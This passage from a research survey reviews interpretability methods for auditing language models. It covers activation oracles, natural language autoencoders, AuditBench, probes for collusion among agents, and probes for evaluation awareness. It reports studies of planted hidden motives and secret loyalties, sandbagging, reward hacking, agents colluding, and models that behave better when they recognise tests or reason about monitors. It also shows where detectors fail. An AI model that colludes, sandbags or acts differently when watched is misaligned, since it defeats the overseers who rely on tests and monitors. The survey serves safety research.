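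*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of this failure came from how researchers scored the answers. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for detecting answers that flatter the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the answer was flattering, even if it still said "No". Asking repeatedly also helps. When an oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its answers were correct. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed on a word, that word was correct 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes.

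### An audit for a hidden motive

The tests so far start from a behaviour researchers already know about. In an auditing trial, researchers train a behaviour into a model, hide it from an auditor, and see whether the auditor can find it. Three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 trial, but people can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore used language-model agents as auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). One agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

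Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in a trial of this kind. They tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing this. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of these behaviours. In a typical successful audit, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

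*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that auditors with NLAs but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. Auditors without NLAs found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but auditors with NLAs still failed in more than five of every six audits. Several of the researchers' choices also favoured the method. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. They checked the grader against 22 reports they had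 marked by hand, then froze it before grading all the runs.

NLAs didn't help when the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, because it then found the invented study almost immediately. They also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect a behaviour it had already seen to its cause.

### AuditBench

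*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared more tools on more models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and a bias against AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or conversations showing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

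The table shows the overall success rates the paper gives for individual tools. In the three tools with the highest rates, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
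| Summaries of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations clearly helped in only one group of models, those trained on documents and then on the milder method of concealment. The average success rate across five of these tools was 46.9% in that group, against 40.2% for chat alone. For models trained on conversations with the milder method, the rate was almost the same as for chat alone. With the stronger method, it was 3.5 points lower than chat alone for models trained on documents and 3.8 points lower for those trained on conversations. Each group had 224 audits per tool, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

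Some tools helped much more with particular models than they did on average. When the auditor could only chat, it found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. It found the bias in 8 audits with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For a model that praised only Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that use activations helped, but having the model write user messages worked in 15 of 16 audits. The simulated users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the clue it needed.

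Auditors also failed to use good evidence. One model passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for programming problems and their input formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. When models were steered towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. A better auditor might therefore get more out of the same tools.

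### When reading activations helps

The two trials don't contradict each other, because AuditBench didn't include NLAs and used a weaker auditor. In another study, Anthropic researchers did test NLAs, on a task closer to predicting behaviour. They showed an agent a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and asked it to judge whether the claim was true. Some agents also received an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, but none of them did better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

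One reason may be that an NLA describes what a model represents at one point in one run. That can be enough to reveal a motive that the model has learned to recognise in itself, as in the Haiku trial. But predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what the model would compute from a different prompt, which the description doesn't cover.

How much these tools help also depends on the behaviour being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of medical models with planted biases. Steering, sparse autoencoder features and a readout of the words that each layer favours all helped auditors find a bias about race, but steering lowered the success rate by 21 points for a bias about age. Audits based on prompts alone succeeded more often when the model tended to mention its bias (correlation 0.79). Tools that use activations can therefore add the most when a model acts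 on something it rarely mentions, though the result for age shows that they can also mislead auditors.

### The web agent that invented page elements

Auditing trials test whether someone can find a behaviour. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain a failure that nobody had planted. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Across 300 tasks, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to something that wasn't on the list.

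The researchers trained linear probes on 70% of the tasks and tested them on unseen tasks. On the unseen tasks, a probe at layer 18 predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Part of this score may come from detecting pages where mistakes are common, since the prompt contains the whole list of actions. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt text would show how much the activations add.

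Steering gave stronger evidence that the direction affects the choice. At its best, it corrected 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.6%, and steering would have caused nearly half of the remaining errors.

Then the researchers changed the format of the list from JSON, a structured data format, to numbered lines. The actions were the same, but the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction apparently reflected the format as well as the mistake. A company that redesigned its agent's prompt could therefore make the probe and the steering less effective without noticing.

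The search for a circuit was less successful. Scrambling the activations for the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, and restoring them at one layer raised it by 0.36, so the list influenced the choice. The researchers couldn't tell which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history even when they scrambled the list. They also strengthened some components of the model and weakened others, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. When they amplified a single component tenfold, the model wrote garbled text, unlike the sensible but nonexistent search boxes it normally invented.

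A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions had no clear connection to the mistake. Patching between successful and failed runs was impossible, since the runs involved different pages and histories. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the action the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs soon diverged.

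The analysis showed that information about the coming mistake is present before the agent acts, and that changing the activations can often prevent it. It didn't explain why the agent chooses a strategy that doesn't fit the page. For this failure, a few lines of code could check every action against the list and do better than the probe. The study is more useful as a warning about agent failures that have no such check, where the same methods would have to work without a list of correct answers.

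### Planted and natural behaviours

Most successful audits involve behaviours that researchers planted, and these may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small part of a model's representations in easily interpreted ways. A behaviour that develops throughout training might be spread more widely. The way researchers plant a behaviour can also reveal it. For the AuditBench models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment method, having the model continue plain text found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits, probably because these models had learned to reproduce documents like those they were trained on. A behaviour that arises naturally may have no such documents for the model to reproduce.

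However, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Many faults arise naturally in models without such training, and a developer may find them through ordinary use. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that they don't know which of their models best resembles a future system with a hidden goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on Opus 4.6 is some of the better evidence on natural behaviour. Automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools, and researchers then used an NLA and an attribution graph to find a possible explanation. They had also seen the replies in the wrong language before analysing the model's internals. In both cases, mechanistic analysis helped to diagnose a known problem, which is easier than finding one that no test has triggered.

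### The dispute over what interpretability is for

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued for a more practical approach. Henry (2026) quotes them in *Unread, Not Unreadable* as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", especially in agents that reason at length in complex settings. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which criticises their position, describes the proposal as moving away from a full understanding of neural networks and judging tools by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks. By that standard, a linear probe that catches more cases than an activation oracle is the better tool, even if it explains less.

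The pragmatic approach fits most of the evidence above. In AuditBench, the best tools were prompting methods, and in the web-agent study a probe was more useful than a circuit. But the approach needs tasks with known answers, and the strongest argument for looking inside a model concerns cases where the answer is unknown. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that a model could become deceptive, pass its tests by deceiving the testers, and then be deployed. Henry adds that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but this wouldn't obviously fool someone reading its activations.

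Behavioural audits sometimes miss hidden behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party only under narrow conditions. Auditors who didn't know the party couldn't reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones. When the researchers revealed both the party and the conditions, the behaviour appeared in 40–70% of conversations, but one model without this training also gave loyal-looking replies in 70%. Sheshadri and colleagues report a similar failure in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trials of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of ability). Auditors who could only prompt the models couldn't identify the sandbaggers. Neither result shows that reading activations would have detected the behaviour.

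Researchers are trying to build detectors for such cases. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), they took conversations in which a model had denied a hidden goal, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes." They then used a probe on the model's activations to classify that answer as true or a lie. The method doesn't require the model to admit anything, but the researchers could check the probe only because they had given the model the goal themselves.

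*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this makes such probes hard to validate. Models with planted goals may also differ from ordinary ones in the length or style of their replies, and a probe could learn that difference instead of deception. According to the essay, probes are reasonable for tasks that people can judge from the text, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People can often judge reward hacking this way too, because the cheating is visible in the code. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its probes need an outside test. For reward hacking, other researchers can check the probes' alarms against what the agents did.

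## Reading activations in groups of agents

Collusion is harder to confirm from text than cheating on a programming test, which is visible in one agent's code. Collusion involves at least two agents, and each message can look harmless by itself. Several researchers have therefore applied mechanistic analysis in simulated multi-agent environments, using open models so they could record the agents' activations.

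### Features in the prisoner's dilemma

In a small 2025 project, two agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played up to 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent either stays silent or confesses. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active as the model processed the history of the game.

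In an agent told always to confess, a feature for "People falling for deception or trickery" was strongly active. But the researchers found features related to deception in almost all the strategies they compared, and they weren't sure why. One possible explanation is that the prompt describes two suspects, a prosecutor and a possible betrayal, and a model reading that story would represent deception whatever it planned to do. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give a model the same story without asking it to play.

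### Probes in "Among Us"

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a richer game, in which five crewmates do chores on a ship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. When someone reports a body, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to expel. The prompts explained the rules but gave no advice on deception.

The researchers trained probes on other text, in which a model was either honest or pretending to be dishonest, and then applied them to the activations of the model Phi-4 on text from the game. The results depended on how much text Phi-4 was given. The AUROC was 0.653 with only an agent's action, such as moving to another room, 0.948 with the agent's written reasoning added, and 1.000 with the full prompt added as well. The deception labels nearly matched which agents were impostors, and the full prompt reveals an agent's role, so the perfect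 score may only mean that the probe detected an impostor's prompt.

The probe also reached 0.984 on spoken statements without the prompt. This is better evidence, because only the statement could reveal the role. But the activations came from a model that had read only that statement, so a careful reader of the text might have done as well.

A sparse autoencoder feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But steering with such features didn't make impostors more honest. Weak steering had no effect, and strong steering made them hallucinate.

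Using the role as a label also hides what impostors do. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the dialogue, but not the activations, from 1,100 games and found that agents deceived mostly by evasion and seldom by outright lies. If an impostor truthfully says that another player went to the weapons room, hoping to cast suspicion on that player, a label based on role counts the statement as deceptive, while one based on truth counts it as honest. *Telling FIBS* reuses the game software but labels a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. Its probes therefore have a narrower target that excludes misleading but true statements.

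### How NARCBench combines the agents' scores

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing collusion detectors. Its training tasks are 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients gets a liver. Two of the four members receive a secret instruction to favour the patient whom the hospital's largest donor prefers, and they agree on their approach in a private channel. All four then discuss the case in public and vote. In the matching control run, all four are honest.

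The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is how far its activations point in the direction the probe learned, so a higher score means its activations look more like a colluder's.

They tried five ways of turning the agents' activations or scores into one number for the group. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two. If four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the highest score is 2.0 and the difference is 1.9. If an unfamiliar task raises every score by 2, the highest score becomes 4.0, which could cause a false alarm, while the difference stays at 1.9. But using the difference means assuming that exactly two of the four agents collude.

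Two of the other three methods use classifiers. One classifier receives four summaries of the scores, such as their range, and the other receives all the agents' activations side by side. The third method does not use the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another. Rose and colleagues argue that no method is likely to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in their activations.

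### Testing the detectors on new tasks

The researchers then applied the detectors to new tasks without retraining them. In a blackjack game, two players secretly shared information about the cards during ordinary table talk, and one used it to place bets. Six kinds of workplace task, including code review and news writing, involved other forms of collusion. The table shows the best and worst AUROC among the five methods.

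| Model behind the agents | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Workplace tasks, best | Workplace tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The best method reached 0.99–1.00 on blackjack for every model, but which method was best varied between models. For GPT-OSS-20B, comparing the agents' activations gave 0.99, while the difference between the top and bottom scores gave 0.40. An operator choosing a method beforehand could have picked either.

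The blackjack test also had only 20 honest games per model. By the zero-failure rule, a detector that raises no false alarm in 20 games could still have a false-alarm rate of 14%. On the workplace tasks, the best method for Llama detected 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Rose and colleagues chose blackjack because the transcripts seemed to contain little evidence of collusion. Qwen3-32B, judging the transcripts, flagged 1 of the 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11, with no false alarms, after seeing examples from the committee tasks. After seeing examples of similar blackjack games, it flagged all 20. The text did contain evidence, but the judge needed examples of what to look for. The probes needed no blackjack examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows what form collusion will take.

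### Collusion that nobody instructed

A company mainly needs to know whether its agents will collude without being told to. To test this, Rose and colleagues used an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for the other to check its work properly, but they sometimes approve each other's work anyway.

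The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The classifier that received all the activations reached an AUROC of 0.73, and the comparison of activations reached 0.64. The three methods that used only the agents' scores stayed at chance level, between 0.49 and 0.51. A probe trained to recognise colluders on committees apparently helped little here.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations and later reflections, and found that they put the collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds. But in episodes that Shi and colleagues had released from the same environment, Mohsin and Rahman (2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*) found that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, while their own probe stayed at 0.50. They say the agents colluded openly in their shared channel. The two studies used different episodes and may have examined different parts of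 the transcripts, so both findings can be right. Agents can also leave plenty of evidence of collusion in what they write without saying that they are colluding.

It isn't clear that all 229 rounds involved collusion, either. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have judged the work badly. Their definition of collusion requires at least two agents, but they counted rounds in which at least one agent colluded. If the agents were just mistaken in many of these rounds, the low scores partly reflect poor labels.

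A second test, based on the agents that shared exploits on a message board, had too few cases to be useful, because only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others. The researchers also applied a probe from one model to another by cutting the activations to the same length. The same position in two models' activations need not represent the same thing, so the AUROCs of 0.55–0.74 are very weak evidence about whether the probe transfers.

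### Agents that received the instruction and refused

Every colluder in NARCBench's training data had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. Rose and colleagues also discarded the runs in which the instructed agents didn't collude, leaving 36 of the 50. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude.

The researchers tried to prevent this by writing each scenario separately, giving some honest agents a forceful manner, and ending with the same request for all four agents. But the secret instruction was still in the colluders' system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first), and it can affect every later activation. The researchers also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. This result rules out some errors in the method, but it can't show whether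 the main probe detects the secret instruction, because neither half had received it.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this directly by running the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. Some agents, called decliners, received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. The decliners refused in 681 of their 706 private replies.

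A probe built with the NARCBench recipe separated agents that colluded from agents that declined to with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the decliners. Both detectors had mostly learned to recognise agents with a secret instruction.

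To fix this, Mohsin and Rahman added decliners to the training data as innocent cases, along with other agents that resemble colluders, such as honest agents who coordinate in private. Their "hard-negative" probe separated colluders from decliners perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On whole episodes before the vote, it detected 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

However, a decliner's prompt differs from a colluder's by one sentence, so the probe could just be detecting that sentence. To test this, the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, then had the model read the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In the same test on a code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction carried most of the signal but probably not all.

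Removing the instruction also gives the probe a kind of input it never saw in training, which could lower its accuracy for unrelated reasons. Another comparison avoids this problem by looking at colluders who received the normal prompt but neither made a private deal nor voted for the option they were supposed to push. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when the colluders acted and 5% for decliners. A version that ran during the discussion usually raised the alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

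The probe's direction marks the instruction, but it also affects whether collusion succeeds. When the researchers erased it from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of episodes instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction didn't lower the rate. However, adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest the direction represents an active goal that the agent hasn't refused. An alarm based on it could help an operator find an agent that a hacker has secretly instructed, but it would be weaker evidence about whether that agent will act.

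### What votes and public messages reveal

The timing of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. If an episode counts as collusive only when every colluder votes for their chosen option, the votes reveal the label. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags any episode containing such a vote. Without using any activations, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing beforehand. AI judges reading the public discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

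To stop a bad decision, a company needs the alarm before the vote. It also needs to count failed attempts, because the same agents might succeed next time. In this benchmark, 588 of 1,000 attempts failed.

The comparison between probes and text monitors is also uneven because they have access to different information. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so even an excellent reader would have had little to find. To estimate how much the public discussion could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman had another model label which option each message supported, then gave a classifier every member's position in every round. It caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, far below the hard-negative probe's 86%. Most of that gap exists because the activations also reflect the secret instruction.

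Most attempts with no public argument failed. In 81% of the successful attempts, at least one colluder had argued openly for the option. Public messages therefore give more warning of harmful collusion than the 57% figure suggests, though honest members may argue for the same option.

### A probe trained on free choices

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same instruction and invitation and telling them they could choose whether to join. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it.

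This "decision" probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from decliners in the earlier experiment, as the table shows.

| Probe | Agents it learned to separate | AUROC, colluders against decliners | AUROC with the instruction removed | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench recipe | Colluders and honest agents | 0.46 | Not reported | 6% |
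| Hard-negative | Colluders and innocent agents, including decliners | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Decision | Joiners and refusers with the same prompt | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19%, or 45% with more innocent examples |

The 0.73 is evidence that the activations partly reflect the decision. But once the instruction and private messages are removed, the two groups differ only in what they wrote in public, so the probe may be picking up clues that a good reader could also find there. The researchers also inferred each agent's choice from its vote and private replies. Agents that joined may have differed from those that refused in other ways.

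The decision probe is a weak alarm. It caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 45% after the researchers added more innocent agents to its training data. Adding more joiners to the data didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents who coordinated in private, so it seems to detect agreement more than secret intent.

### A goal trained into the weights

An agent could also acquire a goal during training, and its prompt wouldn't reveal it. Mohsin and Rahman took replies from colluders that had acted on their instruction, removed the instruction, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies. They fine-tuned another copy on replies from honest coordinators, then gave both copies the same honest prompts in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted 96% of the time for the option that the evidence didn't support, while agents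 running on the second never did.

The hard-negative probe, trained only on agents with ordinary weights, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, so it responds to more than an instruction in the prompt. The decision probe reached 0.928, and two classifiers that read the agents' public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. The hard-negative probe still reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluding agent had publicly argued for the unsupported option.

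The threshold was much less reliable than the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.995 didn't give the operator a usable alarm. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups running on the honest copy and 28% of those running on the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal.

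The researchers trained the goal into the model by having it imitate the colluders' replies, so the probe may also have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style. Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find also applies here. Mohsin and Rahman cite an earlier study by Boxo and colleagues, where probes trained on general examples of deception scored only 0.50–0.57 on a behaviour trained into a model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman's own probes had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of committee they were tested on.

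### Ten collusive episodes in 100,000

Collusion made up about a third of the episodes in Mohsin and Rahman's main test, but it may be far rarer in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents collude in 10 of 100,000 group discussions. The best version of the decision probe catches 45% of attempts, so it would find 4 or 5. A 1% false-alarm rate on the other 99,990 discussions would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

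The share of alarms that are real is:

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of episodes that are collusive, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. With π = 0.0001, r = 0.45 and f = 0.01, about 0.45% of alarms are real, or roughly one in 220. Even a probe that caught all ten cases would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

A stricter threshold helps more. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe's recall falls to 24%, so it would catch 2 or 3 real cases and raise about 100 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at a recall of 45%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 4.5 in 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need roughly 67,000 innocent episodes without a false alarm. Mohsin and Rahman's main test had 1,900 innocent episodes.

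The number of false alarms in real use could be higher or lower than 1,000. Ordinary discussions might trigger fewer, because many of the innocent episodes in the test deliberately resembled collusion. But the same threshold can give a higher false alarm rate on a different task. When the researchers moved the hard-negative probe between committee decisions and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the company would get about 4,000 false alarms.

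The probe could still narrow a search, because people or a slower AI monitor would have to check about 1,000 discussions instead of 100,000, though they would miss more than half of the collusion. The company couldn't use the number of alarms to estimate how common collusion is, or even to distinguish ten collusive discussions from none. By chance alone, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 between batches of this size, which would hide the 4 or 5 real ones.

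### How the experiment gives a probe its meaning

Mohsin and Rahman's three probes use the same model, layers and kind of classifier, and differ only in which agents the researchers chose as examples of collusion and innocence. That choice determined whether the probe mostly detected a secret instruction or at least partly detected a decision. The meaning of a probe's alarm therefore depends on the behavioural experiment that supplied its labels, and a high AUROC doesn't compensate for a comparison missing from that experiment.

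*Telling FIBS* includes a similar comparison for single agents. The researchers secretly told some agents to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work, and counted each agent's steps as innocent until it began that task. A probe that only recognised the instruction would raise false alarms at those steps. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But many of the other innocent steps came from agents with no secret instruction, so the overall score doesn't separately measure how well the probe detects the decision to start.

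A company worried about price collusion would need an experiment that included agents that accept a rival's proposal to fix prices, agents that reject one and agents that never receive one. The researchers would record what each agent did next before training the probe. If they left out the agents that rejected a proposal, the probe might raise an alarm whenever a rival suggested a cartel, even if the agent refused.

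## When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. An agent that notices its rival is simulated might reject the rival's offer to fix prices, but accept the same offer in a real market. If a company trained a probe on such agents as they accepted or rejected offers in the test, the probe would mislead the company.

Simulated environments are particularly prone to being recognised as tests because researchers have to invent everything the agent sees. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Petri, the AI auditor used by Lynch and colleagues, could give the tested model suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. A long run gives an agent more chances to notice such details. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail,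 murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test.

### Four meanings of evaluation awareness

A pricing agent that receives an email from a simulated rival may correctly say, if asked, that the email is part of a test. Its activations may differ from those a real email would produce. It may write in its reasoning that the rival looks fake. It may also refuse to join a cartel that it would have joined if the email had been real. Any of these can happen without the others, and only the change in behaviour makes the test result wrong.

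Researchers test whether models can recognise an evaluation by showing them a mixture of test and real conversations and asking them to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models this way, and 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05–0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

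Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make the model think of tests, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They instead used probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model whether it was in an evaluation, and used the average difference between its activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" as the probe's direction. On questions about testing and deployment, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. On four sets of deception tests, the probe classified as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar.

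### Is the probe detecting a test or a format?

Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which real users seldom ask, so a probe may learn to recognise the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish standard tests from ordinary chats, then rewrote real users' requests in test format. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When Devbunova added reformatted requests and conversational test items to the training data, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

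The improved probe may still have just learned to recognise the datasets, because Devbunova tested it on new examples from the same datasets it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe differently, but it too reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled test problems.

Claims about future models depend on how researchers measure test awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that awareness measured with probes increases with model size as a power law, across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues found a much weaker effect of size when they asked models directly. Larger models may represent a test's format more clearly without being much better at recognising that they are being tested.

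### What models write about being tested

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six open models wrote. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But when GPT-5.4 checked the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Probe scores correlated only weakly with whether a model mentioned a test (at most 0.19), and for most models a random direction did about as well. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

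Training can make models mention tests more often even when nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI studied part of the reasoning model o3's training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also tracked a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, a model told not to use code reasoned about whether a monitor would see it doing so. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, so a simple keyword search could miss this reasoning.

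Later training can make this reasoning rare in what the model writes. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which happened. The same doubt applies to the results in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Training cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the company says better recognition of tests may account for some of the drop.

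### When awareness changes behaviour

Researchers test whether awareness affects behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing the cues. Nayan and colleagues gave one small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of matching requests. It flatly refused 16.5% of the requests that described the situation as real and 10.7% of those that described it as hypothetical.

In a second experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different framings. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models simply behaved better whenever they believed they were being tested, the two additions should have had opposite effects. Both may instead have made the models more careful by drawing attention to the consequences.

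Across all the experiments, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant: models better at spotting tests were also more easily swayed by framing. A single awareness score therefore can't show how far a model's test results will differ from its behaviour in use.

### UK AISI's sabotage case study

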